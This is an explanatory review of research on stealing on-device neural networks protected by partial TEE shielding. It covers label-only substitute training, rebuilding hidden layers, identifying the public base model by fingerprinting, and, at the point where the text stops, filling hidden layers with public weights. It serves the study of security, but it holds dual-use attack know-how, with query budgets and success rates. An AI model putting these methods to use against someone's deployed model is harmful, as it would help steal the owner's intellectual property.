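# Rebuilding the hidden part of a neural network from public pretrained weights

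## What partial shielding of a neural network promises

Partial shielding is a method of protecting a neural network that runs on a phone, camera or other device outside its owner's control. The owner puts a few of the network's layers, or a small share of its weights, in a secure area of the device's processor and leaves the rest in ordinary memory, where whoever holds the device can read it. The readable part is meant to be of little use without the hidden part. This may fail because developers usually build a private network by adapting one that anyone can download. An attacker can download the same network and use its weights in place of the hidden ones.

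*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, lists privacy, response time and bandwidth as reasons to run networks on such devices. The user's data stays on the device, and nothing has to travel to a server and back. The drawback is that the user then has the model too. Half of the defence papers in the review and about a quarter of the attack papers concern theft of intellectual property.

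### Layers, weights and public models

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds some further numbers, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write layer $i$ as

$$f_i(a) = g_i(A_i a + B_i)$$

where $a$ is the input to the layer, $A_i$ holds the weights, $B_i$ holds the biases and $g_i$ is the non-linear function (a common choice simply replaces negative numbers with zero). Training sets $A_i$ and $B_i$, and people often call both of them weights. The architecture is the layout: how many layers, of what size and kind, in what order. Many private networks use a published architecture, so the weights are what the owner has to hide.

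Training starts from a set of weights, the initialization, and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. Training from random weights takes a great many examples. Pretraining does this once, on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. One network in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) identifies 200 species of bird. It started from ImageNet weights and reached 76.5% accuracy with only about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species.

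As Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TEESlice* (2024), companies post pretrained models for free download, usually after training them on public data, which spares a small developer most of the expense of training. Developers therefore often start from a public model. In attacks on partial shielding, the private model they build from it is called the victim model, and the attacker's copy of that private model is called the substitute model.

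### What the secure hardware protects, and at what cost

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the device's owner and operating system cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) divides the protection into confidentiality, integrity and attestation. For confidentiality, the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never holds. For integrity, it prevents the host from altering that memory. For attestation, it signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so a remote model owner can check that the private weights have arrived in a genuine TEE. Intel's SGX isolates part of one program's memory, while AMD's SEV isolates a whole virtual machine. Arm's TrustZone, the usual TEE on small devices, runs a separate system beside the normal one.

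Speed is the obstacle to running the whole network in the TEE. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at about 50 times. That figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which found that an unprotected GPU ran standard image networks with at least 50 times the throughput of an SGX enclave. Part of the gap arose because the enclave ran on a CPU and had no GPU. Another part came from limited memory. SGX processors of the time reserved 128 MB for protected use, while the image network VGG16 takes about 550 MB, and performance drops sharply once a program exceeds the reserve.

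So the ratio depends on which two machines are compared. Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *SPOILER*, still cite "up to 50×", but other recent measurements imply less. *SecureInfer* (2025) splits a language model between SGX and a GPU. The split version had 2.06 times the latency of the GPU alone, and the TEE alone had 4.7 times the latency of the split version, so the TEE took roughly ten times as long as the GPU. The same arithmetic on the figures in *Amulet* (2025) gives between 22 and 43 times. Some data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, now have their own TEE, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured an overhead below 10% on the H100. But Li and colleagues priced an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, against less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090, which has no TEE. On most users' devices, the slowdown from shielding everything remains, although Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues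 (2026), in *TEE-X*, have reduced it for some vision models.

Partial shielding avoids most of the performance penalty of full shielding. The GPU runs the exposed part and passes its intermediate results to the TEE, which computes the shielded part. Depending on the scheme, values may cross the boundary once or many times before the TEE releases the final answer. Designers disagree about what to hide: the last layers, the first layers, a random selection in between, the largest weights, or only the non-linear steps, while disguising the exposed weights. *DarkneTZ* (2020), an early scheme for phones and household devices, hid a single layer with a 3% performance overhead.

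Li and colleagues compare the idea to ordinary software, which keeps its cryptographic keys in the TEE and runs the rest of its code outside. The comparison is weak because code carries no information about a randomly drawn key, whereas fine-tuning normally adjusts all of a network's weights together, on the same private data. The exposed weights may therefore reveal something about the hidden ones. Wilson and colleagues argue for shielding everything because of this kind of leakage, since anything that leaves the TEE gives an attacker extra information.

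### The promise

The security promise of partial shielding is comparative. An attacker who reads the exposed part, and also collects answers from the device, should do no better than an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. (A label is the bare answer, "wren", without the model's confidence in it.) Labels give away something about a model too, and Zhang and colleagues do not ask partial shielding to stop that. They write the condition as

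$$|\text{Security}(C) - \text{Security}_{\text{black}}| < \Delta$$

Here $C$ is a choice of what to hide, and $\text{Security}(C)$ measures how well an attack does against it, so a higher number is worse, despite the name. $\text{Security}_{\text{black}}$ is the same measure when the TEE holds the entire model, and $\Delta$ is the excess over $\text{Security}_{\text{black}}$ that the owner will tolerate. The condition covers both theft of the model and membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data.

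The protection then depends on what the attacker can do, and papers in this field assume a lot, because the attacker owns the device. Kang and colleagues assume root privileges, meaning full control of the operating system. The attacker can read every exposed weight, work out the victim's architecture or an equivalent one, and download public models, including the one that the victim's owner started from. Only the number of queries is limited. Zhang and colleagues allow fewer than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training set, which is fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. This cap is an assumption about the attacker's effort and is not enforced by the TEE.

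Some evidence supports the restriction to labels. Zhang and colleagues inspected the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common on-device tasks, such as face recognition and text scanning. All 24 entries returned only labels. A few face-recognition apps appear under more than one task, so there are closer to 20 distinct apps.

The promise of partial shielding assumes that the hardware does not leak what it is meant to hide. The standard threat model leaves out side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or power use, and it usually leaves out physical attacks on the chip as well. Tramèr and Boneh noted side-channel attacks on SGX in 2018, and Jagielski and colleagues cite one on an ordinary microprocessor that recovered a working equivalent of a neural network from power measurements. Li and colleagues concede that physical attacks on TEEs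 are very strong, but exclude them because the time and labour may cost more than the model is worth. That seems reasonable for a cheap model but less so for a valuable one.

### Stealing a model through its answers

An attacker who sees only labels can still build a copy, and the usual recipe comes from Orekondy and colleagues. The attacker gathers a pool of images, which need not resemble the victim's training data, sends them to the victim and records what comes back. Then the attacker takes a pretrained network and trains it on the recorded pairs, as if the victim's outputs were the correct answers. For each image the training reduces the loss

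$$-\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

where $y_k$ is the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability from the substitute. When the victim returns only a label, $y_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the loss shrinks to a single term.

Orekondy and colleagues tried this on four image classifiers, using 60,000 queries each, drawn at random from general photo collections. The copies reached 0.81 to 0.96 of the victims' accuracy. More than 90% of the bird classifier's species never appeared in the queries, yet a copy trained with ImageNet photographs scored 68.0%, against the victim's 76.5%. Those attacks used full probabilities. Returning only the label weakens the attack but does not stop it. In a test on a classifier with 256 categories, the copy trained on labels alone kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy it reached with full probabilities.

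In these experiments, the victim model and the copy both started from ImageNet weights, so the copy already had much in common with the victim before the first query.

### The two baselines

Zhang and colleagues use this attack to set the two ends of a scale. At the white-box baseline, nothing is shielded, so the attacker copies every weight and gets a substitute identical to the victim without any training. At the black-box baseline, the TEE holds the whole victim, so the attacker must start from the public model and train it on the labels obtained from a small number of queries.

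For ResNet-18, a common image network, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the white-box attacker has a model with 95.91% accuracy, while the black-box attacker gets 19.88%. Blind guessing would give 10%. A partial scheme that works as promised should keep the attacker's accuracy close to 20%.

A black-box attacker already has the public model, so if an attack on a partly shielded network beats the black-box baseline, the exposed private weights must have contributed. In that attack, the attacker initializes a copy with the public weights, replaces them with the victim's wherever those are readable, and then trains it.

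The black-box figure is also low partly because the attacker makes so few queries. Orekondy and colleagues used 60,000 queries on the bird classifier, ten times the size of its training set, whereas the 1% cap would have allowed fewer than 60. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the tasks and outputs differ, but a black-box attacker who can make many queries is clearly much more dangerous than the one in this baseline. A scheme can therefore meet the promise in full and still fail to stop such an attacker from copying the model.

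### Three ways to score a copy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the substitute and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the victim. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small to matter to a person but large enough to alter a model's answer. Some papers report transferability as attack success rate.

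Whether an attacker needs an accurate copy of a model or a faithful one depends on the motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job and has no use for the victim model's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a stand-in for preparing a further attack, and copying the mistakes helps because more adversarial examples carry over from a faithful copy.

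The three can differ. In a hypothetical case, a victim model sorts ten photographs into robins and wrens, and an attacker tests a substitute model on the same photographs.

| Photographs | Victim | Substitute | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | right | right | yes |
| 8 | right | wrong | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right | no |

The substitute gets nine of the ten pictures right, so its accuracy is 90%, better than the victim's 80%. The two models agree on seven pictures, so fidelity is 70%. The attacker then takes five of the pictures that both models get right and alters each one until the substitute gets it wrong. The victim also gets three of the altered pictures wrong, so transferability is 60%. A second substitute that repeated the victim's answer on all ten pictures would have a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of only 80%.

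The more accurate the victim is, the less the substitute's accuracy and fidelity can differ. If the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the substitute's is $b$, both are right on at least $a + b - 1$ of the inputs, and they agree wherever both are right. A victim at 96% and a substitute at 90% therefore have a fidelity of at least 86%. Transferability has no such minimum, because the altered images lie outside the test set, and it also depends on how the attacker makes them. Zhang and colleagues use a standard method that alters the image in seven steps and keeps every input value within 0.03 of the original.

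## Rebuilding hidden layers without a public model

An attacker who fills a hidden part with public weights uses both those weights and the victim's exposed ones. To measure how much the exposed weights help on their own, a researcher can fill the hidden part with random numbers instead and train from there. Several groups have run this version of the attack, mostly on CIFAR-10. Their results range from full recovery to no benefit, depending on the size and position of the hidden part.

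### One missing layer at the end

In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested a case where only one layer was missing. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, on CIFAR-10, then replaced its last dense layer (a layer in which every output depends on every input) with random weights. They retrained on 1% of the dataset, or about 500 images, and the network regained its original accuracy within 20 epochs (passes through those images). They used the test to criticize schemes such as DarkneTZ, which shield the last layers and leave the earlier ones readable.

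The test hid only a small part of the network. In the standard version of LeNet-5, the last layer turns 84 numbers into 10 scores, so it holds 850 of the network's roughly 62,000 weights and biases, or 1.4%. The test also had no black-box comparison. A LeNet-5 trained from scratch on 500 images would almost certainly do much worse than the original, but Liu and colleagues give no figure for it.

The easy recovery has a simple mathematical explanation. Let $h(x)$ stand for the 84 numbers that the exposed layers compute from an image $x$. The missing layer computes

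$$z = W h(x) + b$$

and the network answers with the class that has the highest score in $z$. The exposed layers are exact copies of the victim's, so $h(x)$ is exact too, and the attacker only has to find $W$ and $b$. If the attacker holds the exposed layers fixed, the usual training loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The hard part of the job, turning pixels into useful features, is already done.

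If the device returned the scores themselves, the attacker would hardly need to train. Each query would give one linear equation per class, in 85 unknowns (84 weights and a bias), so 85 suitable queries would determine the layer exactly. A label reveals only that one score was higher than the other nine, so the attacker needs more queries and gets an approximation. That is enough, because any $W$ and $b$ that give the right class the highest score will work.

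A hidden layer in the middle of a network can be just as easy to replace if its output goes back to readable memory. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, raises this as one of two objections to partial shielding; the other is that exposed trained layers make retraining easier. The attacker records what enters the TEE and what comes out, then trains a replacement layer on those pairs. This training doesn't need the rest of the network, and several hidden layers can be replaced one at a time wherever the values between them are visible. The design in *TBNet* therefore sends data into the TEE but lets only the final answer out.

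### Weights missing from every layer

Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, spread the hidden weights across the whole network. They assume an attacker who taps the wires between an accelerator chip, such as a GPU, and its memory. Their scheme, SEAL, encrypts part of the data on those wires, and this encryption replaces the TEE used in other schemes. Encrypting everything is slow because a hardware encryption engine handles about 8 GB per second, while the memory connection carries more than 160 GB per second. In their simulations, full encryption cut a GPU's instruction rate by 30–38% on complete networks.

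Within a layer, SEAL groups the weights that act on the same input channel, adds up their absolute values, and encrypts the groups with the largest sums. It also encrypts the channels of intermediate data that those weights act on, because otherwise an attacker who saw a layer's inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ could solve $Y = X\omega$ for the hidden weights $\omega$. SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final dense layer, because they are next to inputs and outputs that the attacker knows.

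To decide how much to encrypt, Zuo and colleagues attacked three image networks: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They trained these victim networks on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave the other 5,000 to the attacker. The attacker made 40,000 more by shifting those images in the directions that change a substitute model's answers fastest, and collected the victim's labels. The attacker then copied the exposed weights, started the hidden ones at random values from a normal distribution, and trained only those. For the black-box baseline, the attacker trained the same architecture from random weights on the same data.

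The white-box substitute had about 94% accuracy and the black-box one about 75%. With 20% of each partly encrypted layer hidden, the attacker's substitute averaged 80%, so the exposed weights added 5 points out of a possible 19. With 40% or more hidden, they added almost nothing.

Preventing adversarial examples from transferring to the victim required hiding a slightly larger share of the weights. Zuo and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples on each substitute, each aimed at a particular wrong answer. About 20% of those made on the black-box substitute fooled the victim. The rate rose quickly when SEAL hid less than 40% of the weights, and was close to the black-box rate or lower when it hid 50% or more. They chose 50%, which, together with more efficient storage of the encryption counters, kept the slowdown to 5–7%.

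This is weaker evidence for partial shielding than it looks, because the percentages leave out the layers that SEAL encrypts completely. In ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer alone has about 2.4 million of the network's 11 million weights. A nominal 20% therefore hides about 37% of that network, and a nominal 50% hides about 60%.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. An attacker can always discard the exposed weights and run the black-box attack, so if the substitute does worse than the black-box baseline, the attack has used those weights badly. Zuo and colleagues suggest this happens because the exposed weights are the least important ones in each layer, and holding them fixed may interfere with training the others. They did not report an attack that also let the exposed weights change. The 50% threshold therefore applies to this one attack, and a better attack might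 still work with more of the network hidden.

Their black-box attacker was also unusually strong, which left less room for exposed weights to help. It reached 75% with 45,000 labelled images and no pretrained weights, compared with roughly 20% for Zhang and colleagues' baseline.

### Several missing layers at the end

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a network's weights from a chip's power use. This is a different kind of theft, but the study gives results for gaps of many lengths. The attacker runs known inputs through the device, records a power trace for each, and looks for the weights that best explain the traces. The attack must start at the input and go layer by layer, because the attacker needs one layer's outputs to work out the next layer's weights.

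Qaiss and colleagues simulated traces without measurement noise, and depth still made the attack much harder. For VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, they needed 500 traces to approximate the second layer well, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. For ResNet-18, even 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough to recover the whole network. An attacker who runs out of traces or money has only the early layers, much like an attacker facing a scheme that shields the end of a network.

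Qaiss and colleagues then tested how useful those early layers were. They kept the recovered layers, reinitialized the others and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The new layers presumably started from random values, since they mention no public weights and compare the result with a substitute trained from scratch. The victims were VGG-11, ResNet-18 and a smaller eight-layer network, with accuracies of 92.78%, 92.59% and 84.45%. For each number of recovered layers, they measured how many labelled images the attacker needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy, up to the full training set of 50,000. On all three networks, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of images needed.

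Qaiss and colleagues' adversarial examples transferred better to the victim when the attacker had recovered more layers. Transferability fell towards that of an ordinary substitute as the attacker had to retrain more of the network. They made the examples only on substitutes within 1.1 points of the victim's accuracy, and took the median of three training runs. Since these substitutes were about equally accurate, accuracy cannot explain the difference. An attacker with enough data to match the victim's accuracy anyway would therefore still gain from reading the exposed layers. The likely reason is that an adversarial example exploits the features a network computes, and a substitute with the victim's own early layers computes many of the same ones.

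An attacker who has an approximation of every layer does not need to retrain. A copy of the eight-layer network built from 5,000 noise-free traces matched the victim's accuracy, and adversarial examples made on that copy fooled the victim almost as often as white-box examples did.

Power analysis is not yet a practical way to get these layers. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise at a level estimated from an earlier physical attack, they exactly recovered only 33.9% of another trained network's first-layer weights from 12.24 million traces. But this hardly matters for partial shielding, where the attacker can read the exposed layers from memory.

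### Why the length and position of the gap matter

With one layer missing, the attacker knows exactly what goes into it and has labels for what should come out. Two missing layers in a row compute

$$z = W_2\, g(W_1 h(x))$$

where $g$ is the non-linear function between them (the biases are left out here). The attacker still knows $h(x)$ and the label, but has no examples of the values that should pass from one layer to the other. Training has to find $W_1$ and $W_2$ together, each adapting to a partner that is still wrong, and the loss is no longer convex. A longer gap also means more weights to set from the same number of labels. The last layer of LeNet-5 has 850, while a single large layer of ResNet-18 has over two million.

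In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how the number of layers to relearn affects accuracy. They trained an eight-layer network on about 645,000 photographs from half of ImageNet's categories. They then froze the first few layers, reset the rest to random weights and retrained those on the same photographs. The network returned to nearly its original accuracy of 62.5% when it had one or two layers to relearn, but fell short with three or four, even though the frozen layers and the training data were unchanged.

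Yosinski and colleagues attribute the shortfall to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other in complicated ways during the original training. The new layers could not relearn that fit while the layers below them stayed frozen. When the researchers also trained the copied layers, the shortfall disappeared. This is another reason to think an attacker could do better against SEAL by training the exposed weights too.

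The shortfall also disappeared when they froze only the first one or two layers and relearned the other six or seven. So retraining can fill a long gap if there is enough data. Relearning seven of eight layers on the full training set is close to training the network again, which works. A long gap is a barrier for an attacker with a few hundred labels, so the gap length needed to stop an attacker depends on the query limit as much as on the network.

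Yosinski and colleagues always removed the later layers. A gap at the start of a network can be much harder to fill, at least in language models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, studied models whose vendor publishes some layers and keeps the others secret, so an attacker has to rebuild the missing ones. Their attacker gave the hidden layers random weights and then fine-tuned the model on 51,000 examples. On Llama2-70B, hiding the first two layers protected the model far better than hiding the last two. With the first two hidden, or 2.5% of the weights, the rebuilt model kept on average 21.9% of the original's benchmark scores, about the same as the 22.8% it kept with every layer hidden.

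Both figures are close to what a model could score by guessing. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing earns a fair score, and the substitutes scored zero on the programming tests. More data made little difference. On the smaller Llama2-7B, using nearly ten times as many examples raised the average from 25.3% to 25.8%.

Huang and colleagues also hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time. Hiding any one of roughly the first eight layers protected the model as well as hiding all of it, but hiding a later layer protected it less. All the layers are the same size, so the number of missing weights cannot explain the difference. Errors appear to grow as they pass through the network. When Huang and colleagues slightly changed the first layer's weights, the effect on the intermediate values grew at each later layer. A substitute with a poor first layer therefore feeds bad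 inputs to every later layer, even the accurate ones, while a poor last layer leaves all the earlier values correct.

The advantage of hiding early layers may depend on the attacker starting from random weights. Huang and colleagues attacked downloadable models but treated the hidden layers as unknown, so their result applies to a victim with no related public model. If the victim is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker can download the public model's trained weights for those layers before querying the victim.

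## Identifying the public model a private one was built from

To fill hidden layers with downloaded weights, the attacker has to know which model to download. One architecture can have many sets of pretrained weights, so knowing the architecture is not enough. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) review 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They treat the architecture and the use of pretrained weights as separate parts of what an attacker knows, and argue that earlier work overlooked the pretrained weights.

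Keeping the public model's identity secret gives the private model's owner some protection when the TEE holds the whole network, but much less when an attacker can read part of it.

### Identification from the device's answers

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the earlier of two well-known methods in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). To make adversarial examples for private image classifiers, they needed to identify the public model underneath. They studied classifiers whose owners had copied every layer but the last from a public model, left those layers unchanged, and trained a new last layer. Such a classifier again computes $z = W h(x) + b$, but here $h(x)$ comes from the copied public layers, and only $W$ and $b$ belong to the owner. The attacker can compute $h$ for any public model, so they can search for an image that makes every number in $h(x)$ close to zero.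 The scores $z$ are then roughly $b$, whose entries turn out to be nearly equal, so the classifier spreads its confidence almost evenly over all the classes. An image designed for the wrong public model does not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues measured the spread of confidence across classes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class gets the same confidence and close to 1 when one class gets nearly all of it. They had seven candidate public models and a private classifier built from each. With ten images per candidate, testing one classifier against all seven candidates took 70 queries. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one, so they matched all seven classifiers to their public models. They could also tell apart two releases of Google's InceptionV3, which share an architecture but have different weights.

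This method needs confidence scores, but none of the apps that Zhang and colleagues inspected returned them. It also fails if the owner retrained more than the last layer. On two classifiers retrained this way, the coefficient was always above 0.839.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, found a way to do it with labels alone. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x$ and constructs a second image $x'$ that minimizes

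$$\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert_2$$

so that the public model's layers compute nearly the same values for both. The second image often looks like noise to a person. A private classifier that contains those layers will usually give both images the same label, whatever its later layers do. The attacker sends pairs made for each candidate and chooses the candidate whose pairs agree most often.

They tried this on 126 classifiers, built from seven public models for six different tasks. The copied layers were again unchanged.

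| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 40% |
| 5 | 70 | 84% |
| 10 | 140 | 95% |
| 20 | 280 | 98% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues cap the number of queries at 1% of the training set, which gives an attacker just under 500 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using 20 pairs per candidate would leave about 200 queries for training the substitute. One of the other tasks had only 5,000 training images, so the cap would allow three pairs per candidate and leave almost no queries for training. Having to identify the public model could therefore be a real obstacle when the training set is small and the attacker sees only labels.

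Identification accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more of the copied layers. The correct candidate's lead shrank most in networks with batch normalization, including ResNet-18. These networks rescale their intermediate values using averages from the training data, and fine-tuning updates those averages.

An owner can also hide the public model deliberately. Wang and colleagues retrained their classifiers with an extra term in the loss that pushed the intermediate values away from the public model's. The coefficient for the right candidate rose above 0.98, so that candidate looked like a wrong one. When Chen and colleagues tried a version of this defence on 21 CIFAR-10 classifiers, correct identifications fell from 21 to 7, and the classifiers lost no accuracy. The main drawback was longer training, which went from minutes to two hours for Wang and colleagues' face classifier.

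### What the exposed layers add

With partial shielding, the attacker may not need any of these queries. The exposed weights are stored in memory as arrays, and the attacker can infer a layer's design from the shape of its array. In the standard PyTorch versions, for example, the first layers of ResNet-18, VGG16 and AlexNet all have 64 filters, but the filters are 7 by 7 pixels in ResNet-18, 3 by 3 in VGG16 and 11 by 11 in AlexNet. Even if a scheme hides the first layer, the later ones still have recognizable shapes.

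The exposed layers also limit what the hidden ones can be. If the last layer before a gap produces 128 channels and the first layer after it accepts 256, the missing layers must turn 128 channels into 256. The attacker can also see the size of the data passed between the GPU and the TEE. If the architecture is a published one, a handful of such clues should leave few possibilities, though Zhang and colleagues assume this step can be done and cite existing techniques for it.

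Two sets of weights for the same architecture have the same shapes, so telling them apart requires comparing their values. If the owner left the copied layers unchanged, the exposed weights are identical to those in the public file, and a simple comparison identifies the public model. If the owner fine-tuned those layers, their weights will usually still be close to the public values.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test of whether two models started from the same random weights. The test relies on the order of the units in a layer being arbitrary. Shuffling them, and adjusting the next layer to match, doesn't change the model's output. If two models were trained independently, similar units should therefore be in the same positions only by chance.

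The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity, and then checks whether the paired units are in the same order. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. The rank correlation between the two orders gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well. The tester can set the false positive rate by choosing a threshold for the p-value.

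Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

The test works on one layer at a time and then combines the results, so an attacker should be able to run it on whichever layers of a partly shielded model are exposed. Zhu and colleagues did not try this. The test might also defeat the retraining defence, which Wang and colleagues tested only against their own query method. A couple of hours of retraining seems unlikely to hide a link that was still detectable after training on 750 billion tokens.

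Shuffling the units after fine-tuning defeats the basic test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one for layers in which two weight tables feed the same units. A shuffle that preserves the model's output must reorder both tables in the same way. The test therefore matches units between the two models twice, once using each table, and checks that the two matchings agree. It still detected the link when they replaced any one of a model's 32 such layers with a version trained from scratch.

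### Other tests for language models

Much of the recent work on this problem is meant to help enforce licences when an auditor suspects that a company has fine-tuned someone else's model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the suspect model's answers. They send the same random prompts to the suspect and to a candidate ancestor, and count how often both give the same next token. They conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every model in a control group.

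The test was tried with 3,000 prompts on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It found 80–90% of the true links between models, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct. Choosing the prompts on which the candidate and control models disagreed most gave similar accuracy with only 500 prompts. Using more prompts found more true links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to detect resemblances between unrelated models.

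Such resemblances are useless to an attacker who needs weights. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared models by the words that their late internal values point to on 250 fixed prompts. Models trained independently on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, against 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base. After correcting for differences in vocabulary, the averages were 0.35 and 0.33. If an attacker picked a model trained on the same data from a different random start, its layers would not fit the exposed ones. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base models of five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its R1 model. The right base ranked first for one model and second for the other four.

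Other methods that use internal values have done better on easier tasks. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's refusal vector, a pattern in its internal values linked to declining requests, to assign all 76 derived models to the right one of six families. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that unrelated models can score as high as 0.976 on CKA, a common measure of similarity between internal values, when the tester uses 200 prompts and each prompt yields 8,192 numbers. A corrected version of the measure removes most of this bias.

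Some tests use only the weights. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce each model to eight numbers that describe how its weights vary with depth. On 120 pairs of models, the method identified 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the unrelated pairs. Small deliberate changes to the weights moved one related pair just below the threshold for being flagged, while raising the altered model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 3%.

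Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined three earlier weight-based methods and found that all three gave high scores to models with a shared base. The methods had trouble distinguishing models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models. This weakness hardly matters for filling hidden layers, because weights from a model of another size would not normally fit.

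An attacker can also tolerate more errors than an auditor, because a false match only wastes the attacker's computing time but may lead an auditor into a lawsuit. The attacker can build a substitute from each of the leading candidates, train them all on the same labels, and keep the one that best predicts a few labels held back from training. Since this doesn't require extra queries for each candidate, a test that ranks the right model in the top two is nearly as useful as one that ranks it first.

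### When identification fails

If the public model is missing from the attacker's pool, a test may report no match or name the wrong model. In their image experiments, Chen and colleagues built 18 classifiers from GoogLeNet and left GoogLeNet out of the pool. Their method correctly reported no match for 13 of them and named a wrong model for the other five.

Building on an unpublished model protects the owner only if that model does not itself come from a published one. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through an intermediate model, Code Llama, but Zhu and colleagues could link it directly to Llama 2, so keeping Code Llama private would not have hidden the link. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also reach a proprietary model by posing as a customer, if the provider lets customers build on it.

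A custom architecture helps hide a private model's origin if the owner designed it independently, because no public model then has layers of the right shape. Trimming a public model is less effective. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had supplied the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B and 1B.

A model trained from scratch has no public model behind it to identify, even if the owner used public data. Zhu and colleagues trained two near-identical models on the same data from different random weights, and their tests correctly found no clear link. But many owners have too little data to train from scratch. Using ten photographs of each of 65 people, Wang and colleagues reached 93.47% accuracy when they started from a public face-recognition model, but did little better than guessing when they trained the same architecture from random weights.

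There is only indirect evidence of how often deployed models fall into these groups. In 2018, Wang and colleagues followed the tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch, all of which taught users to build on a small set of hosted models. From each tutorial, they trained a classifier using the option that retrains only the last layer, then identified the public model behind it. For ethical reasons, they did not test customers' models. The larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, drawn from popular Hugging Face models with under a billion parameters, had 57 pretrained models and 383 derived ones. This suggests that building on public models is common, but the collection was a benchmark rather than a survey, and private models on devices may differ from published ones.

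## Filling hidden layers with public weights: the 2023 tests

An attacker who has found the right public model can use its weights wherever the victim's are missing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on published partial-shielding schemes in a paper posted in October 2023 and presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. With at most a few hundred labels, their attacker usually recovered most of the victim's accuracy. The tests are good evidence that the exposed weights reveal a great deal, but weaker evidence of how much the public weights contribute, because the researchers did not run the attack without them.

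### The attack step by step

The attacker works out the victim's architecture and downloads a matching public model. The attacker then replaces the public model's weights with the victim's wherever the victim's are readable, before starting any training.

A formula makes the overwriting step exact. Let $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ be the list of public weights and $\theta_{\text{vic}}$ the victim's weights in the same order. Let $m$ be a list with a 1 for each hidden weight and a 0 for each exposed one. The substitute starts from

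$$\theta_{\text{init}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{pub}} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{\text{vic}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The difference between the victim and this starting point is

$$\theta_{\text{vic}} - \theta_{\text{init}} = m \odot (\theta_{\text{vic}} - \theta_{\text{pub}})$$

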